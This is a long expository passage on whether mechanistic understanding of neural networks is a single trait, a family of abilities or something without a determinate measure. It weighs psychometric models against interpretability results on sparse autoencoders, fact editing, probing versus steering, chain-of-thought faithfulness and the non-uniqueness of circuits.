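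A narrow range of quality has a similar effect. Suppose two tests each give a score of f + e, where e has variance 0.5 and is independent between tests. If the bearers vary widely and f has variance 1, the tests correlate at 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the bearers are similar and f has variance 0.1, the same tests correlate at 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Reliability also falls from 0.67 to 0.17, because it is the share of score variance that comes from f. A researcher who corrected for both noise and narrow range could therefore correct for the same problem twice.

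The same would happen in a study of people. Ten interpretability researchers from one laboratory, all with similar training, might show almost no correlation between how well they predict a network's behavior and how well they repair it, while a sample that included beginners might show a strong one.

Noise pulls correlations towards zero but doesn't reverse them, so it can't explain why, across 35 SAEs, TPP rose with one measure of the truth and fell with the other. Anyone who defends the hypothesis by blaming noise should estimate the measures' reliabilities separately, because otherwise they could explain away any low correlation.

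### How several things can look like a single trait

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can fit one factor perfectly when no general ability exists. Suppose that understanding a network consists of 1,000 small, unrelated pieces of knowledge, such as what a particular head copies or how patching can mislead. Each test draws on a random selection of them. If predicting ablations uses 640 pieces and locating a mechanism uses 490, about 314 will be in both, and the correlation between the scores is

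314 / √(640 × 490) = 0.56

If repairing uses 360 pieces and describing uses 250, the other correlations also match the earlier table, and all three products are again 0.168. Each test's loading is now the square root of the proportion of knowledge it uses, so the loadings describe how broad the tests are. f corresponds only to the total of what a researcher knows.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different alternative in 2006, which they called mutualism. In their model of intelligence, abilities begin separately but help each other to grow. A researcher who can locate mechanisms finds it easier to predict what ablations will do, and a failed prediction sends her back to look for a component she missed. With two abilities, the levels she eventually reaches are

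a = A + m·b and b = B + m·a

where A and B are the levels she would reach if neither ability helped the other, and m is the strength of the help. If A and B are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between a and b is 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.3 it is 0.55, close to the value that loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 produced. Mutualism does predict something that a fixed trait doesn't, which is that the correlations should be weak among beginners and grow as they study.

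Meaningless questions can also produce good results. In 2017, Andrew Maul reported three studies in which people answered deliberately uninterpretable questionnaires, one about "gavagai", a made-up word. The answers passed the standard checks, including reliability and factor analysis. Mijke Rhemtulla, Borsboom and Riet van Bork replied that interchangeable questions will always look excellent on these checks, and that people may have supplied their own meaning and really differed in their beliefs about it. Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020), who investigated the effect in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, agree that Maul's results don't discredit factor analysis. The results are still a reason to avoid tests made of nearly identical questions. Fifty ablation questions with the same wording would probably yield one strong factor regardless of what people relied on to answer them,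 so a tester learns more from tasks that have little in common except the need to understand the network.

Metrics for feature attribution, which scores parts of an input by their influence on the output, show how agreement between measures can mislead. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, found that three measures of how simple an explanation is, including entropy and sparseness, correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. But when Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations, metrics based on entropy and sparseness gave better scores to the damaged versions.

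### A common cause outside the construct

Something other than understanding may also raise all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the results of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. A supporter of the single-trait hypothesis would hope to find a similar result for understanding.

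But this factor may largely stand for model size, like the one that Kearns examined. Kearns therefore proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size affects a model's capabilities and the capabilities affect its scores, with room for measurement error:

size → capabilities → benchmark scores

On results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted better than an ordinary factor model by indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. The analysis of 156 models used different benchmarks, so its factor may have a different explanation, but its fit alone can't rule out the same one.

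A team's computing budget could play the same role in interpretability. If budget correlated with the four tests at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and nothing else connected them, the tests would correlate with each other exactly as in the table. Predicting and repairing correlate at 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6, so a tester who had recorded the budgets would find no correlation between the two among teams with equal budgets. She should still hesitate to remove the effect of budget from the scores, because a team that can run more experiments may learn more about the network. Giving every team the same budget would avoid the problem.

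Among SAEs, sparsity is the obvious candidate for a factor that the metrics share. Karvonen and colleagues report that many of their metrics correlate strongly with sparsity, and they advise researchers to compare SAEs at several sparsity levels. A factor analysis of their 200 SAEs that didn't account for sparsity might mostly recover differences in sparsity.

### What would test the hypothesis

A study of people would need many participants. The standard error of a correlation of 0.42 is about 0.19 with 20 researchers and 0.06 with 200, and few studies could recruit 200 people who know how to patch a transformer. Automated agents are easier to test in large numbers, but many of them are the same few language models with different instructions, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. Researchers would also have to show that the tests measure the same thing in agents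 as in people.

Experiments could distinguish between the rival models with fewer participants. Suppose a tester teaches half the participants about the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, then gives everyone the four tests. If the lesson raises understanding as a single trait, all four scores should rise in proportion to their loadings. On Thomson's account, scores should improve only on questions that use the new knowledge. Under mutualism, scores on those questions would improve first, and others would follow as people kept working.

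The second result seems most likely, at least right after the lesson, and it would count against a single trait even if the correlations between people fitted one factor perfectly. A defender of the single-trait hypothesis could reply that the lesson changed only eᵢ for the questions about backup heads, not f, but would then have to explain what kind of learning about a network does change f.

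## The hypothesis that understanding is a family of abilities

The family hypothesis holds that mechanistic understanding consists of distinct abilities, and that a person, method or agent can be strong in one and weak in another. If a lesson on backup heads improves only the answers that involve backup heads, for example, there may be no single trait behind every score. Alison Hills's account of understanding is a natural starting point because it already takes the form of a list.

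### From Hills's list to a list for networks

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Hills asks what it takes to understand why p, where p is some fact and q is the reason for it. The person must believe that q is why p, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude that p from the information that q;
- draw the corresponding conclusion p′ from q′ in a similar case;
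- give q as the explanation when told that p;
- give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

For GPT-2 Small, p might be that the model answers "Mary", and q that the S-inhibition heads reduce the name mover heads' attention to the repeated name. A student who has only memorised the paper would fail Hills's items about similar cases.

Interpretability researchers ask for a somewhat different set of abilities:

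| Ability | Example with GPT-2 Small | Closest item in Hills's list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Say which name the model will choose from three | Concluding p′ from q′ |
| Locating the responsible parts | Find the heads that detect the repetition | Giving q, when told that p |
| Changing behaviour on purpose | Make the model choose the repeated name and change nothing else | None |
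| Repairing a fault | Stop the errors that occur when both names appear twice | Giving q′, when told that p′ (diagnosis only) |
| Rebuilding the algorithm | Write a program that picks the name by the same steps | None |
| Explaining to others | Teach a colleague to make the same predictions | Explaining in her own words |

The abilities Hills lists are mostly inferences, but changing a network also takes skill with software. Philosophers disagree about whether that skill is part of understanding. In *Understanding: Not Know-How*, Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding consists of abilities, but argues that they are the cognitive abilities involved in ordinary knowledge of facts, not practical know-how. On her view, a researcher who fails to steer a model might still understand it well and be clumsy with the tools. A tester could allow for this by letting participants specify a change and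 having a program carry it out.

People can also succeed at some of these tasks without any understanding of the mechanism. Anyone can change a language model's behaviour by rewording the prompt, and ARC built a good network for the same task as its trained 432-parameter model without learning how the trained model works. So a list of tasks isn't enough to define the family. The tester also has to design each task so that people need to know something about the mechanism to succeed.

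### Frameworks with several scores

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Kristian Gonzalez Barman and colleagues take an approach close to Hills's, treating understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks. They propose questions at different levels, some requiring information, others an explanation, and others an answer about what would have happened if things had been different. For GPT-2 Small, a tester could ask which heads attend to the repeated name, why the model answers "Mary", and what it would answer without its S-inhibition heads.

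Talk of levels suggests that people who can answer the what-if questions can also answer the easier ones. This is testable and could easily be false, because an experienced researcher might correctly guess the effect of removing some heads without knowing which heads they are.

The evaluation framework that Barez and colleagues propose for interpretability has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | What has the attribute |
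|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions? | The method |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | The explanation |
| Stability | Do the findings survive a new random seed, small changes in settings, or a paraphrase of the input? | The method |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The explanation |
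| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation to predict behaviour and fix errors, and do they read it the same way? | The people using it |

Only the last row concerns anyone's understanding. Its measures include debugging utility, which is how much an explanation raises the probability that people will fix an error. The other rows concern qualities that an explanation or method could have even if nobody used it. Barman's questions, by contrast, test the person or AI system whose understanding is being assessed.

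Some of the five dimensions disagree even about a single circuit. Under attribution faithfulness, Barez and colleagues include a measure of how much of a behaviour returns when researchers patch the identified parts:

recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

Under causal validity, they include

necessity = 1 − (score without the parts / original score)

For the name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee's experiment gives a recovery of 0.964, but the original ablation in the full model gives a necessity of only 0.05. The two experiments altered the network in different ways, but most of the gap is due to the backup heads, which take over when the name-mover heads are ablated. Both scores are correct, and averaging them to about 0.51 would hide this compensation.

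Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report all five dimensions instead of only the favourable ones. They admit that their metrics are not uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method that excels at factual recall may do poorly on reasoning. The framework is sensible advice about what to check, but it isn't evidence that five separate attributes exist, which would require data on how the scores vary together across many methods or people.

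### Knowing where a fact is stored and knowing where to edit it

The best-known example of two abilities being separate involves locating and editing facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the model's representation of the subject, which in the Seattle example cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001. It then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

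The edits used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They were no more successful where tracing located the fact, even though ROME's inventors had picked the layer from average tracing results. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

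These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's edits nearly always succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict. On average, ROME achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. The 94.7 per cent is probably due mostly to the poor results at the last layer. Still, tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits at other layers changed them anyway, so researchers don't need to know where a fact is stored to overwrite it.

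Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task. In one, much like tracing, the edit had to raise the probability of the correct answer with noise added to the subject. Tracing results were related to success on this variant, although the choice of layer still mattered much more. The relation between locating and editing therefore depends partly on how similar the two tasks are, as Thomson's model of overlapping pieces of knowledge would predict.

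Later work used stronger edits. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an earlier finding about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Researchers had trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and chosen the 16 heads with the best probes. Adding a steering vector to those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch confirmed that steering these heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seems like good evidence that the probes had found where the model represents truth.

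They then replaced the steering vectors with edits optimised for the task, using pairs of true and false answers. At the 16 chosen heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. At random heads, they often worked just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

The earlier agreement between probing and steering probably came from using the same data for both. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers gives both a poor probe and a noisy steering vector. When Wang and Veitch found the edits another way, the agreement largely disappeared. But an optimised edit might create a new mechanism instead of using the existing one. If so, its success at a random head is weak evidence of what that head normally does, and editing is a poor test of whether someone has found the original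 mechanism.

### Detecting a concept and steering by it

Probing and steering can give different results even when both use the same direction in a network's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites work by Tan and colleagues (2024) as an example in which steering along a direction found by an accurate probe did not reliably change behaviour. It explains such cases with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions, which distinguishes association from intervention. Probing can test whether certain activations go with refusals, for example, while steering can test whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses.

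Suppose a toy network has two activations, u and v, that both encode whether a request is harmful and are equal on every ordinary input. The score for refusing is 4u, so adding 1 to u raises the score by 4, while changing v has no effect. A probe that reads v is exactly as accurate on ordinary inputs as one that reads u, so a researcher would have to intervene on the activations to choose between the probes, however many ordinary inputs she had.

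AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on both detection and steering. For detection, a method has to recognise from a model's activations whether a text involves a concept. For steering, it has to bring the concept into the model's answers without spoiling them. On two Gemma models, one of the best detectors was simply the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. But the best way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt, which beat every method that worked on the model's internals.

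This looks like a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists see when, for example, one patient has lost speech but not comprehension and another shows the reverse. Here, though, the comparison is between methods, and one of them, prompting, involves no explanation of the network. The result is therefore stronger evidence that detecting and steering are different tasks than that they are different parts of understanding. SAEs were not competitive at either task, while ReFT-r1, a new method that uses a small trained edit, did well at both.

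### Overlap and causal effect

Written explanations can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this reasoning involves the same internal features as answering directly. They ran five models on four sets of questions, with and without the reasoning, and used an SAE to list the features active at the answer each time.

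Three of their metrics measure how much the two lists overlap. The simplest is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either run. A fourth metric, Δp, is how far the probability of the answer falls when they remove the shared features from the direct run. For Qwen3-8B on easy science questions, the probability fell by 0.94 on average, but by no more than 0.18 when they removed other active features as a control.

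If overlap and Δp both reflected how faithful the reasoning is, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The average rank correlations were between −0.02 and 0.22 for every model, question set and overlap metric. When overlap on the main metric was above its median, Δp was above its own median 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance.

A ceiling effect may partly explain the low correlation in a few cases, since half the easy science questions had a Δp of about 1 for the two Qwen models. But the correlations were also low on harder questions, where Δp had plenty of room to vary. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap shows which features the two runs share, but not how much those features contribute to the answer.

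They also compared Δp with existing tests of faithfulness on one model. Δp correlated at about 0.10 with tests that alter the text of the reasoning and at 0.25 with one that makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in a step. They say weak correlations are to be expected because the tests probe different dimensions. That may be right, but a test that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with the others. The case for separate dimensions would be stronger if different measures of the same dimension were shown to agree.

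### Separating abilities from test methods

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check this, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares the correlations among all the scores. With only one method, she can't tell whether two scores agree because the traits are related or because the tests are alike.

Suppose 200 people take tests of two abilities, predicting the effects of ablations and repairing faults. Each ability has a written exam and a practical session with the network. In this invented example, the reliabilities are in brackets:

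| | Predicting, written | Repairing, written | Predicting, practical | Repairing, practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting, written | (0.85) | | | |
| Repairing, written | 0.45 | (0.85) | | |
| Predicting, practical | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Repairing, practical | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | (0.85) |

Tests that use different methods correlate at 0.60 when they measure the same ability, which is evidence of convergent validity, and at 0.30 when they measure different abilities, which is evidence of discriminant validity. When tests of different abilities share a method, the correlation rises to 0.45. The extra 0.15 comes from the method, perhaps because some people write better exam answers. A tester who used only written exams would therefore overestimate how closely the abilities are related.

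If the methods have nothing else in common, the correlation between the abilities themselves is

√[(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.60)] = 0.50

This figure should be 0 if the abilities are unrelated and 1 if understanding is a single trait, in which case people who repair well in practical sessions should do as well on the written prediction exam as on the written repair exam. The estimate is sensitive to anything that helps people on every test. For example, if general reasoning ability adds 0.10 to each correlation between a written and a practical test, the abilities correlate at 0.20/0.50, or 0.40.

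No published study of interpretability seems to have used such a matrix on people. The chain-of-thought experiments come close to one for explanations, because Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated them with different SAEs. With Gemma-2-2B on logic questions, making the SAE four times as wide gave values of Δp that correlated at 0.91 with the originals. The main overlap metric correlated at 0.80 with itself in the same way. The correlation between overlap and Δp was only 0.14. If 0.91 and 0.80 were reliabilities, correcting for noise would raise it to

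0.14 / √(0.91 × 0.80) = 0.16

This comparison is rough because it mixes two kinds of correlation, and two SAEs applied to the same activations are hardly independent methods. But even with reliabilities of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.28, so noise doesn't explain why overlap and causal effect disagree.

Circuits would be good material for a fuller matrix. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes software with thirteen methods for finding circuits and six diagnostics for judging them. The software includes several diagnostics because changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods by faithfulness. Researchers could use it to compare a circuit's stability and faithfulness across search methods based on gradients, pruning and training. If a diagnostic gave consistent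 results only within one kind of search, its scores would partly reflect the search method.

### What kind of family

Saying that understanding is a family leaves open how its members are related. There are at least four possibilities, which differ in what they predict once the tester has removed noise and the effects of method:

| Structure | Correlations between abilities | What a total score means |
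|---|---|---|
| Separate traits | Zero | A mixture of unrelated things |
| Correlated traits | Between 0 and 1, in any pattern | A rough summary that hides strengths and weaknesses |
| General factor plus specific abilities | Products of each ability's loading on the general factor | Partly the general factor |
| Formative index | Any, including negative | Whatever the chosen weights make it mean |

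A general factor would partly restore the single-trait hypothesis. If the loadings on it are 0.8 for predicting, 0.7 for locating and 0.5 for repairing, then predicting correlates at 0.56 with locating and 0.40 with repairing, and locating correlates at 0.35 with repairing. The general factor accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in predicting but only 25 per cent in repairing, so someone choosing an engineer to fix a medical model should test her on repairs rather than rely on her general score.

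Correlated traits without a general factor would explain these three correlations equally well. Testing for a general factor, like testing for a single trait, takes at least four measures, and even then mutualism could produce the same pattern.

Whoever builds a formative index chooses which abilities to include and how much weight to give each. Suppose researcher A scores 80 for predicting and 40 for repairing, while researcher B scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 57.5. If repairing counts twice as much as predicting, B leads by 60 to 53.3. No further data about the researchers would show which weights are right. A laboratory choosing its next experiment might reasonably favour A, and a hospital with a faulty model might favour B.

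This isn't a defect if everyone knows that the weights reflect a purpose. Problems arise when a laboratory calls its index "understanding" and readers assume that the laboratory has discovered a quantity. A profile, with one score for each ability, avoids having to choose weights, though someone still has to decide which abilities to include.

In people, the abilities that make up understanding seem most likely to be correlated traits, since locating a component often helps someone predict what removing it will do. The experiments on facts, attention heads and chains of thought can't confirm this, because none of them measured how abilities vary from person to person.

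### Whether better methods would bring the abilities together

A supporter of the single-trait hypothesis could blame the dissociations on poor methods. On this view, a probe that classifies well but steers badly only roughly approximates the right direction, and a more accurate probe would do both well.

Some evidence fits this reading. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes in three models for a direction associated with capitulation, in which a model flips its answer. Removing the direction had no effect in the models where the probe scored 0.632 and 0.710, but reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points in the model where it scored 0.778. Even the weakest probe was clearly better than chance, so researchers who checked only its statistical significance would have expected removing the direction to reduce flips. However, if only one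 of three models shows an effect, it will be the one with the best probe a third of the time by chance. The models also differ in other ways, and the paper does not generalise a threshold from them. This reading also predicts ReFT-r1's good results at both detection and steering.

The truthfulness experiments instead suggest that understanding is a family of abilities. With better edits, locating and steering agreed less, because their earlier agreement had depended on shared data. The measures of overlap and causal effect in chains of thought were each fairly consistent across SAEs but hardly correlated with each other.

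Another defence is that the understanding was only partial. Causal tracing shows where restoring a fact's representation brings back the right answer, but not how later layers use it. Hase and colleagues suggest that a better mechanistic understanding may not always help people change a model's behaviour. A critic could reply that anyone who really understood how GPT-J recalls facts would also know why layer 6 is a good place to edit. This is a fair objection to drawing a general conclusion from one method of localisation.

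Someone with complete understanding of a network would presumably succeed at every task, but that wouldn't show that understanding is a single trait. Someone with a perfect command of French and Japanese would get full marks in both, yet the two are separate abilities, because most people who are better than others at French are not equally better at Japanese. Evidence for a single trait has to come from people, methods or agents whose understanding is incomplete, and those are the only ones anyone can test at present.

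Defenders of the family hypothesis could avoid refutation by adding a new ability whenever two scores disagree. They could separate predicting the effects of ablations from predicting the effects of steering, then divide each by network, until there were as many abilities as tests. A reasonable rule would be to count two abilities as distinct only if their correlation, corrected for noise, stays well below 1 across different methods and on a network not used in the original study. By that rule, overlap and causal effect are good candidates for separate properties of explanations, although the evidence comes from one study that used only SAEs. To apply the rule to people, researchers would first need to collect the matrix.

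## The hypothesis that there is nothing determinate to measure

A matrix of test scores is worth collecting only if the tests have correct answers. Some results in interpretability suggest that the question of how a network performs a task often has no single correct answer, or that the answer depends on who is asking. If so, a score for mechanistic understanding might not measure anything definite.

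### What makes a question ill-posed

Early in the twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem. It must have a solution, the solution must be unique, and it must change only a little when the data change a little. A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed.

Simple arithmetic has an example of each failure. No real number has a square of −1, so asking for one fails existence. Many pairs of numbers add up to 10, so asking for "the" pair fails uniqueness. Rounding down to a whole number fails stability, because 2.999 becomes 2 and 3.000 becomes 3.

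Adding a condition can often repair an ill-posed problem. Of all the pairs of numbers that add up to 10, only 5 and 5 has the smallest possible sum of squares. But the person asking chose that condition, and nothing in the original problem required it.

In interpretability, the data are a network's weights and its responses to interventions, and the solution is supposed to be its mechanism. The argument that understanding has no determinate measure runs as follows:

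1. To score someone's understanding of a network, a tester has to compare her account with a correct account of the mechanism.
2. An account is correct if it passes the tests that researchers accept, such as reproducing the network's outputs and responding to interventions as the network does.
3. Several incompatible accounts often pass these tests.
4. The person's score depends on which of them the tester uses as the answer key.
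5. So the score has no determinate target.

The first premise is false for some tasks. If a researcher predicts what a network will do without neuron 4, a tester can check the prediction by deleting the neuron, whatever anyone believes about the mechanism. The premise is more plausible for tasks in which people must locate or explain a mechanism. A realist could also reject the second premise, because an account might pass every accepted test and still be wrong. Most of the evidence concerns the third premise.

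### Many mechanisms for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right.

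Next, they tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. The same neuron can often be read in several ways. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if she counts only 2. Her choice limits how she can read the later neurons, but usually leaves more than one possibility. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

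Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons, by testing two candidate algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A" and accepts either. The tests used interchange interventions, which swap in values from a second input. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of mapping them onto its neurons.

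The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These results are evidence against uniqueness, but perhaps weaker evidence than they appear. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so an account has very little behaviour to explain. The number of accounts fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to four, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some of them out. Nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check whether this trend continues. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

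The 85 circuits need not conflict, either. A full description of the XOR network could list every circuit that is enough by itself, just as a description of a plane that can fly on either of two engines would list both. The circuits conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the only mechanism. The readings are harder to reconcile, because nothing about a neuron that adds its inputs makes it an OR gate rather than an AND gate.

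### Matching any algorithm to any network

In larger networks, researchers usually allow a variable to be spread over many neurons. They look for a reversible map φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, with a separate group of coordinates for each variable in the algorithm. They swap values in those coordinates, convert back, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. Most use only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

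Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
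- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues regard these assumptions as reasonable, though the second and third can fail in some networks. The theorem works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. With a complicated enough φ, every combination of values that a swap creates can therefore convert back into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The match then depends on both the network and how φ was built.

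Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using the indirect object identification task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They applied it to Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, even when fully trained.

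This is the most extreme failure of uniqueness for scoring. A tester who accepted any account that passed such a test would have to give full marks to everyone who named an algorithm that solves the task.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly as the model itself got better at the task. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, not that researchers can learn one from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor, apparently because φ had learned something about the particular names.

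Even so, they could not find a principled reason to stop at linear maps. Linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the right answer, so these maps may also do part of the task. Some networks also seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss that information.

### High scores for untrained networks

A network might have no mechanism simpler than the network itself. A high score on an interpretability metric would be evidence that a learned mechanism exists, but only if networks that have learned nothing got low scores.

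Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each SAE feature from texts that activated it. A language model then used only the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature.

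For the largest model, scores were about as good with random weights as with trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation. Training made more difference in smaller models.

Many of the descriptions of random networks may have been correct. A network with random weights still processes the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds only to "river", and describing the feature that way is accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. A simple measure of that variety distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the description scores had not done.

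Heap and colleagues' results mean that a high average score is poor evidence of a learned mechanism, but they leave open whether one exists. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for an ordinary SAE. But each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Learning therefore does raise scores on the usual metrics, but the scores barely differ between a little learning and a lot.

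### Circuits that change size

Hadamard's condition of stability matters whenever researchers report the size of a circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure size by replacing some components' activations with those from another prompt. If the model then gives the other prompt's answer, those components carry the answer. The circuit's size is the smallest number of components for which this happens at a rate above a threshold τ.

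Suppose τ is 0.9, the best set of three components succeeds 90.1 per cent of the time, and no pair reaches 90 per cent. The circuit's size is then 3. If a little more training lowers the 90.1 to 89.9, the size becomes at least 4, although the network has barely changed. He and colleagues saw jumps like this during training in ten small networks, with no change in accuracy. In one language model, with τ at 0.95, the circuit grew from two attention heads to three and then shrank back to two.

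This instability comes from the threshold. The success rate of the best three components changes gradually, so a tester can avoid the problem by asking about the rate instead of the size.

He and colleagues also trained 30 small networks that all perform a task perfectly. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of them needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Here the circuits differ between networks, whereas the 85 XOR circuits were all in one network. Each of the 30 networks has a definite circuit size, but an observer could not work it out from the network's outputs alone.

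### The assumptions behind a causal claim

If a problem has several solutions, justifying the choice of one requires extra assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers rarely state these assumptions. Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification. For example, a researcher who patches a head and sees the answer change has validated the claim that the patch has an effect. She can identify the head as part of the normal mechanism only if she also assumes that the patch did not activate a route the network doesn't ordinarily use.

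Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. They judged that in five papers the researchers had used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed, and that in three more the researchers had partly done so.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, neither coder recorded a dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed any section in the main text. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used validation scores in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu chose the papers to cover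 different methods and don't offer the figures as estimates for the whole field.

The verdict on the indirect-object paper seems a little harsh. Lin and Liu count it among the five, but the paper tests whether its circuit is complete and reports the cases in which the circuit fails. The audit describes what researchers write down. A mechanism could be unique even if nobody had stated the assumptions that single it out, so the audit does not itself threaten any of Hadamard's conditions.

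### Purpose and level of description

Méloux and colleagues found many explanations even after fixing the purpose and level of explanation. Another argument for indeterminacy is that people seek explanations for different purposes and at different levels.

One researcher might know the steps by which GPT-2 Small picks the name but not which attention heads carry them out, while another can list the heads but has only a vague idea of what they compute. The first would be better at inventing prompts that confuse the model, and the second at removing the heads it doesn't need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on what its reader wants to do. On that view, if no purpose has priority, there may be no fact about which researcher understands the model better overall.

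That conclusion is premature. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and either can be measured once we specify which we mean. Similarly, a tester can specify a purpose, such as removing attention heads, and ask who understands the model better for that purpose.

The comparison with speed is imperfect, because we can convert one of the passenger's speeds into the other if we know the train's speed, whereas no formula converts understanding for one purpose into understanding for another. The argument from purpose therefore leaves plenty to measure, but it gives us reason to doubt that one number will serve every purpose.

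### Asking a narrower question

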